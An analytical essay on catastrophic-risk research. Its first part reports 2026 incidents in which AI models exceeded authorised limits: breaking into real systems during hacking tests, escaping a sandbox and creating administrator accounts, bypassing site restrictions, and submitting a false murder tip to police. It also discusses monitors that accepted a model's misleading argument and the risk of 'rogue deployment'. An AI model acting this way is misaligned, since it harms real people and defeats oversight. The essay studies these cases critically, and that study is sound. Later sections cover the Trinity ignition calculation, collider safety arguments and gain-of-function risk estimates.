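Anthropic had the model's full written reasoning and still misjudged it for about six weeks, which partly supports the worry in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers cannot tell what a model is really pursuing. But the models' aims stayed narrow. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise, concealed its actions or cooperated with other agents. OpenAI's agents did cooperate, but they too were trying to finish their tests.

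The record also gives some evidence on whether developers learn from small failures. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that watches for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

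This is real progress, and it came quickly, but every fix followed a failure that Anthropic's checks had not predicted. One kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. The comparison between old and new models also comes from a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the scenario was simulated.

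This problem also arose at a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and had deliberately left internet access on for its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, or about one in five, Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's first search had found break-ins in only six runs, or one in 23,500. The two rates are hard to compare because few of Anthropic's runs are likely to have combined an open internet connection with a task that the model could not finish inside the exercise.

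### False forms and a murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts a set of milder cases into four kinds. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that should have required a fee or a pass, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

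The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The model filled in the form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

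The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached a detective. The police did not know about it until Anthropic called them almost twelve weeks later, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

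Anthropic found that all these cases together had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less serious than the hacking incidents. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) opens with that judgement, which seems right. If the false tip had reached investigators, it would have wasted their time and perhaps directed suspicion at an innocent person, but this harm would have been far from catastrophic.

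The October cases matter mainly because they cast doubt on Anthropic's view in September that such misbehaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Haiku sent a false statement to the police even though nobody had asked it to attack anything. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This is a weaker form of the failure in the hacking tests.

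Anthropic responded by changing its training and suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. Southern (2026) reported the suspension on 11 October in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### How self-improvement would move danger into the laboratory

Recursive self-improvement would put much more at risk than a stolen set of test answers. It begins when AI systems take over parts of AI research. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models could hardly program four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

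If this help makes research faster, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more of the work. The size of the gain depends on what remains for people and slow experiments. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast, rising to 5.3 times if AI does nine tenths of the work at that speed. The tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall speed for a long time, and the biggest gains come near the end, as AI takes over the last of them. A company could therefore see modest acceleration for years and then a lot within a short time.

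According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the time needed for innovation will shrink from months to seconds. That is hard to believe, because training a large model takes weeks on many thousands of chips, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the result. Better methods could shorten the wait, but nothing suggests that they could reduce it to seconds.

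Faster research would also widen the gap between the models inside a company and those the public can use. If a company took three months to test and release a model, and its research had doubled in speed, its newest systems would advance as much in that time as they once did in six months. Governments and outside researchers would be studying models further and further behind the company's newest.

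Supervision would become harder at the same time, because agents would write more code and people would not read it faster. OpenAI's agents already put in more workdays than its researchers. The work is also unusually sensitive, since a model that helps to train its successor can influence the successor's goals. A fault such as biased reasoning could pass from one model to the next, or lead an agent to misreport the tests meant to find it, even if the laboratory released nothing and had no plans to.

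METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, looked for an early form of this danger in its first Frontier Risk Report. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs by itself without human knowledge. The events at OpenAI a few weeks later, when models created administrator accounts for themselves, make that conclusion look reasonable.

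Self-improvement would not make deployment safer, though, because a much stronger model would also be more useful to a terrorist or dictator once it was on sale or stolen.

### What METR measured

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

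The estimate rests on internal data that Anthropic let METR see. Readers cannot check much of it and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR has at least been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its position on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded survey of how staff used the models. In November, METR added that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

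The term "well-specified" matters because it limits the claim to tasks with a clear goal and measure of success, such as making a program run faster. Choosing which question to study, or noticing that a result is too good to be true, is much harder to specify. If AI speeds up only well-specified tasks, these other tasks will increasingly limit the pace of research. A doubling could also be a single step up to a new, steady speed. To show that the process is self-reinforcing, METR would have to find that the acceleration was itself increasing.

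On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A company can meet this threshold by observing a sufficient speed-up or by expecting one, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The statement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The filing was also written for prospective shareholders, who tend to favour fast progress, so METR's outside estimate deserves more weight.

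### Reasons for reassurance

The actual harm was small. The incidents exposed credentials, destroyed some records and left several companies with a lot of repair work, but nobody is known to have been physically injured. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Measured by current deaths, AI research ranks near the bottom of any list of dangerous activities.

Much of the exposure was also a matter of choice, because researchers can test a model without connecting it to the internet. Anthropic decided to do this in October, and the UK institute no longer leaves access on by default. Isolated tests are less realistic, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. The isolation also has to work, and OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents. Still, a laboratory can reverse a decision to give a model internet access within hours, whereas it cannot recall a released model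 that thousands of people have copied.

Another point in the laboratories' favour is that the tests exist to make deployment safer. OpenAI runs ExploitGym to learn which safeguards a model will need before release. If developers gave up such tests because some go wrong, they would release models without knowing what those models could do, and expose the public to the danger.

On 20 October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

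This is reassuring about the summer of 2026 but much less so about later years. If the risk is low because the systems' abilities are limited, the reassurance lasts only as long as those limits do, and METR's own November estimate implies that they are receding about twice as fast as before. Control methods would have to improve at a similar speed to keep the risk low. Anthropic's reduction in the failure rate from 80% to 30% shows that such gains are possible, but 30% would be intolerable in a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

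### The proposal to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing the most advanced AI research. His company had been moving in this direction since June, when Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark told CNN that the industry was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", the appeal to the US government that Amodei and other company leaders also backed, according to Fortune (2026).

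In the September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic says it wants "a coordinated, verifiable approach" that gives alignment and security research time to keep up with what models can do. The incidents show why that time matters. Anthropic took from January to August to discover one break-in, and a faster schedule would have put several stronger models into the same faulty tests before anyone noticed.

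One objection is that the companies are asking for something they will not do themselves. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies had paused some training or releases but that "neither is stopping", and called "pacing" an anodyne term. Anthropic usually answers that it would achieve little by stopping alone. That argument is coherent, but it is also convenient, because it lets the company keep competing in a race it warns about. The summer's pauses do show that developers can stop particular projects quickly when they want to. OpenAI, for example, halted its research model within a week of tracing the attack.

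Rivals may not agree to slow down. OpenAI argued for a different approach in June, the day before Anthropic's post appeared, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. But OpenAI's chief scientist later signed the July statement. The Council on Foreign Relations article also argues that the AI race cannot slow down. Competition makes an agreement difficult, but it is also the main reason to want one. Rivals in other fields have sometimes held back together, as biologists have with certain experiments. A slowdown confined to American companies could still be worse than none if it gave the lead to less careful developers.

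Newport's proposal to give up only the unsupervised hacking agents would sacrifice less than a general slowdown. It would probably have prevented the worst of the 2026 incidents, but not the false murder tip. It would also do little about AI self-improvement, which relies on agents that write code and run experiments.

Verification may be the hardest problem. Under a rule against AI-accelerated research, each company would need to know how much of its rivals' progress came from AI, and that information is in closely guarded internal records. METR obtained such records from Anthropic, which supports pacing, but even then could not publish the most informative part. An agreement among rivals, some in countries that distrust each other, would need inspectors who have at least as much access as METR had and can share their findings without revealing the methods they inspected.

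## The 1940s calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In a comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" appeal, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao fears that an arms race with China will push developers into terrible risks. Zhao cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a precedent, writing that its scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere and ran their test anyway. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, replies that this gets the history wrong. The scientists did ask whether the test could end the world, but they worked out an answer before running it.

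### Teller's question and Bethe's answer

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and a few colleagues met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Edward Teller was already thinking about a weapon in which the heat of fission (the splitting of heavy nuclei) would start fusion (the joining of light ones). He asked whether the same heat might also fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that released enough energy to fuse the surrounding nitrogen, the reaction could spread across the planet.

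Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. They discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a Michigan lake and agreed that they needed more experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, had done the calculation. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his answer rested on theory alone. In an interview that Horgan (2023) reprints in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Trinity, the first bomb test, in July 1945, he worried only that the device would fail to explode. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment Horgan adds to the interview, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject by old age and played down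 how concerned he and his colleagues had been in 1945.

### The energy budget

The fullest account of the reasoning is a secret report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, the year after the test. They treated the question as a budget. A nitrogen reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which pick up energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so they escape without heating the air next to the fireball. The three physicists defined a safety factor:

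safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. When the physicists didn't know a value, they chose a pessimistic one. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most dangerous of the likely reactions.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, and by thousands of times at lower temperatures. The smallest safety factor was 1.6, at a temperature thousands of times that of the Sun's centre. That is uncomfortably close to 1, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. Fast particles would carry the energy away from a small volume, so an entire sphere 57 metres in radius would have to be that hot. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* estimates that the Trinity bomb fell short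 of this by a factor of about 100 million.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not rule out that the air might burn in some more complicated way that their model left out, and they asked for further work because they had so little experimental data. Wiescher and Langanke describe how physicists at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, measured the reaction in the early 1950s with a purpose-built accelerator and found fusion less likely than the three had assumed. Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the whole calculation, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb at least hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than any ever built.

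So Zhao is wrong about the gamble, but the way the scientists reached their answer deserves some criticism. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) notes that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculation, so it got less outside review than an ordinary academic paper, and that the people who did check it badly wanted the bomb. Ord thinks the project could have asked a second team to work on the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the best case for stopping. He also doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had any right to decide for everyone else.

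If only the Manhattan Project had stopped, the danger would have remained, because a German bomb would have heated the air just as much. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control, and getting no final answer.

### Three in a million

Many accounts say that Compton approved the test because the chance of disaster was just under three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces the figure to a 1959 magazine interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck. Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop if the chance was more than three in a million, and that the calculation gave slightly less. Other accounts, including Horgan's, give one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

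No known calculation supports either number. LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which Kent could derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about Compton's number through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large", and said that Compton had never seen the calculations. However, Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton probably did give the number.

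The interview is therefore almost worthless as evidence of the physical risk, though fair evidence of how much risk one senior scientist thought he could accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals roughly 6,900 expected deaths. Kent notes that no controversy followed when the magazine's readers learned of this in 1959.

### The lithium error at Castle Bravo

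On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 5 megatons, the energy of 5 million tons of TNT, but it produced three times as much. They had expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to react and assumed that the lithium-7 would not, but the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. A congressman on the atomic energy committee said "you might say it was out of control", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*.

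Ord uses the Castle Bravo error to cast doubt on the earlier calculation. The Castle Bravo team had spent longer on their problem and knew more about fusion, yet they overlooked an important reaction. Ord thinks people should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error when all humanity is at risk, and he is not sure the wartime scientists met that standard.

I think the comparison is only partly fair. The Castle Bravo team were trying to predict a yield accurately, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to find an upper limit and deliberately exaggerated the danger. A threefold error would have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6 but made little difference to the 100-million-fold shortfall. The ignition report also overlooked a reaction, in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the share of that carbon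 in the air. The reaction did not affect the risk of ignition, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not have known in advance that whatever they had missed would be harmless.

### A formula for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this worry into a formula. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they give the chance on the assumption that their own argument is sound. The full probability is

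P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is unlikely, say one in a thousand again. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

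The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The assumed one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw matches the low end of an estimate Ord and colleagues cite, that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal in the field got as much scrutiny as the best ones.

The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If that chance were one in a million in this example, the total chance of disaster would be only about two in a billion. The formula is useful for showing that a very small estimate deserves little trust, but not for producing a better one.

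### The particle colliders

The formula's main test case was the particle collider, a machine that smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000, some people feared it would make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

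Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. One group used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that at least one does is about 0.3%, more than a million times the group's limit.

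A second group made a more embarrassing mistake by saying, in the first version of their review, that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew such reassurances and said their case rested on theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets do not exist. Kent accepts that this may be defensible, but he objects that officials had approved the collider partly because of the original version and, as far as he knew, never sought approval again.

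Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler flaw in the argument from the Earth's survival. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, even if most planets do not, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

Physicists did better with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, where the main fear was a black hole, by giving three arguments in sequence. Any black hole the collider made would be so small that it should evaporate at once. If such black holes do not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones, which would have stopped inside the Earth. If both arguments fail, any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense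 stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument still applies if the one before it fails, which shrinks the second term of the formula.

The physicists published no probability, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of their own reasoning, so the figure is of little use, but the three arguments are still good.

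### Why nobody can do the same sum for AI

The physicists of the 1940s knew which reaction might ignite the air and which law governed the heat loss, and they could use worst-case values for the quantities they did not know. AI researchers cannot do a comparable calculation. The equation for gradient descent shows how training changes a model's parameters, but there is no accepted way to calculate from it what the model's aims will be or how likely people are to lose control of it. A laboratory therefore has no safety factor to use in deciding whether to stop.

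Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to fill this gap by calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported that he and three of his students proposed this in May 2025. Tegmark's own calculation gave 90%. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he said "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and hopes that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety rules.

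The name is unfortunate, since Compton's number seems not to have come from a calculation. An AI company could easily repeat that mistake by publishing a precise figure without sound evidence for it. The best-known statements from inside the companies do not meet Tegmark's demand. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is one employee's judgement, and Anthropic's claim of low risk in the summer of 2026 concerned the models it had then, not a superintelligence. Tegmark's 90% is also open to question, because it describes a kind of system that nobody has built, and no experiment has yet tested whether his method works for one.

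AI research has no equivalent calculation, which clearly makes it worse than the Trinity test in one respect. Oppenheimer's team could have found a safety factor below 1 and called off the test, whereas AI developers have no result that would force them to stop. They also can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody has objective probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them with the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, who had no large trials to draw on either. Carrying on as before is also a choice, so people who must choose have to use rough expert judgement.

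But ignorance of a risk pulls extreme estimates towards the middle without making the risk itself larger. Ord and colleagues point out that this applies to very high estimates as well as very low ones. Suppose someone gives the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* an even chance of being sound, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% if it is sound and 3% if it is not. The formula then gives a risk of 49%. The missing calculation is therefore as much a reason to doubt the book's near-certainty as to doubt an estimate of almost zero.

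A sceptic could argue that the gap makes the fear less credible. Teller named a reaction, so Bethe could check it, but nobody can refute a fear that has no mechanism. By the same reasoning, people might worry about dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

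AI differs from the pencil because Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mechanism for catastrophe, though only in words. The agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox went through the early steps of that mechanism on a small scale, but the later steps are still conjecture. The sceptic is right that this should lower confidence in any particular story of how the world ends. It does not justify much confidence in safety, because the Castle Bravo team had no mechanism in mind for a 15-megaton explosion before their bomb produced one.

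The chance that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere was close to zero, and the physicists had good reasons to think so before they ran it. AI developers cannot give equally good reasons to think a superintelligence would be safe, so on present evidence, building one would be the more reckless experiment.

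## Research on dangerous pathogens and mirror bacteria

Virologists who make pathogens more contagious fall between the bomb physicists, who could calculate their risk, and AI developers, who cannot. No equation gives the chance that a virus will escape, but critics have used the record of laboratory accidents to estimate how many deaths the work should be expected to cause. Their highest estimates make it the closest rival to AI as the most dangerous kind of research. The danger also clearly comes from the research itself, because nobody plans to release the modified pathogens.

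Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless. The dispute is about a small part of it, in which scientists make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm.

### The bird flu experiments

In the early 2000s the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, scientists worried that it might evolve to do so, and two laboratories tried to learn which genetic changes would be a warning sign. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious among ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result with a different experiment.

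The US government had helped fund this work. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals not publish it, because the details might help someone build a weapon. In early 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, but it lasted more than eight months. The journals eventually published both papers.

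In October 2014 the government went further and stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had more than 250 active projects on these viruses, and the pause affected 18 of them.

### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, supported the pause because nobody had yet done a rigorous risk assessment. To show that one was possible, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, sketched a calculation for laboratories that create deadly, contagious flu strains:

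expected deaths = P(infection) × P(spread | infection) × deaths in a pandemic

For the first term, they used reports from American high-security laboratories, whose staff had caught 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the second, they used models of how often an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. For the third, they multiplied the share of humanity infected in past flu pandemics by a world population of 7 billion and by the fatality rate among those infected. The fatality rate could be 1% for a much weakened virus or 60% for one as lethal as H5N1 appeared to be.

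| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection per year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Share of humanity infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those infected who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded the result to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They give the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, apparently a slip for 20 million, since only the larger figure fits their inputs and result.) Most of the range comes from the fatality rate, which nobody can know before the virus exists. At the upper figure, five such laboratories would cause 7 million expected deaths a year, matching tobacco's annual death toll. A second set of accident records, from NIH's own laboratories,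 gave higher estimates, between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, Fouchier answered that these figures ignored the precautions in his laboratory. He pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus. His staff worked through sealed gloves in airtight cabinets, were vaccinated against H5N1, and would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any possible exposure. He estimated how much each precaution reduced the risk and multiplied the reductions. He concluded that, with ten people working there, an infection that spread to others would occur far less often than once in 33 billion years.

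| Term, per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Chance that it spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of both | 0.01% to 0.12% | 2.5 to 30 in a trillion | 40 million |

The largest difference is in the chance of spread, and nearly all of it comes from two assumptions. Fouchier assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed 100 times less virus, and that quarantine would cut transmission another 100-fold.

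Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, put the first factor closer to 5 or 8 and said that no data supported the second. Both precautions also depend on someone noticing the infection in time. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless, and gloves and vaccines in that laboratory do not protect people in the one that receives the material. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is also compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is only slightly lower than the figure Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

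Fouchier calculated the risk as if the precautions fail independently, but a single unnoticed mistake can defeat several of them at once. In their work on particle colliders, Ord and his colleagues used a formula that accounts for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. If there is only a 1% chance that Fouchier's assumptions are wrong, and the risk in that case is 0.01% a year (the lowest figure his critics gave), the formula gives a total risk of about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his estimate.

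The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also hard to believe, because it requires a virus that spreads like seasonal flu and still kills 60% of those it infects. Fouchier noted that more than a century of flu research had produced no recorded release, although some scientists blame a laboratory accident for the 1977 Russian flu. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* states that the 11 laboratory infections reported in the United States from 2004 to 2010 caused no deaths and did not spread to anyone else.

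During the funding pause, NIH commissioned a fuller assessment from the firm Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of American research would start a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. Gryphon thought that an escaped natural flu strain might kill 4 million to 80 million people. Together, these estimates imply between 640 and 640,000 expected deaths a year, well below the toll from tobacco, though an enhanced strain could kill more.

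A second disagreement, about benefits, doesn't depend on these numbers. Fouchier first called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but later argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people. If his later view is right, the experiments are safer but also less useful, because their purpose was to identify which wild strains threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby give the example of a method that produces a strain dangerous to humans one time in four. The risk is a quarter of what it would be if every strain were dangerous, but three in four warnings based on the method are false.

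Fouchier's best point is that flu pandemics arise naturally about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from animals than from a laboratory. Research that made natural pandemics even slightly less deadly could therefore justify some risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance. They also want to compare these experiments with the safer research the same money would buy, which seems the right comparison.

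### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In 2017, case-by-case review of risky projects replaced the funding pause. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order directing officials to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) promised enforcement that earlier policies had lacked. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky virology.

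The administration finally released its policy on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that would make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the result could seriously damage society. Work that merely might have such a result needs a favourable review from an independent board. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to write the detailed guidance, and the 2025 order's suspension remains in force until they do.

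The policy has two large gaps. It does not ban privately funded research, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would require new legislation. It also does not restrict purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The White House has promised only a group to monitor developments at the intersection of biology and AI.

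Some specialists think the policy already goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that other experts have similar fears. How much useful work the policy stops will depend on how reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences", which could cover a great deal of research or very little.

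Government weapons programs also carry this risk, and funding rules for civilian science would not prevent an accident in one. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's response to Covid-19 under President Biden, told Axios that the scenario he fears most is "an accidental release from a deliberate program" (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026).

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria with all of these molecules reversed.

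In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Less than six years later, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues asked that nobody create them, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024). The 38 authors included Inglesby and several researchers who had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. Most of them had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

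They fear mirror bacteria because immune cells recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and may not recognise reversed ones. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut and the body clears them, but it might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. Animals and plants rely on similar defences, so a single kind of mirror bacterium might infect a huge range of species.

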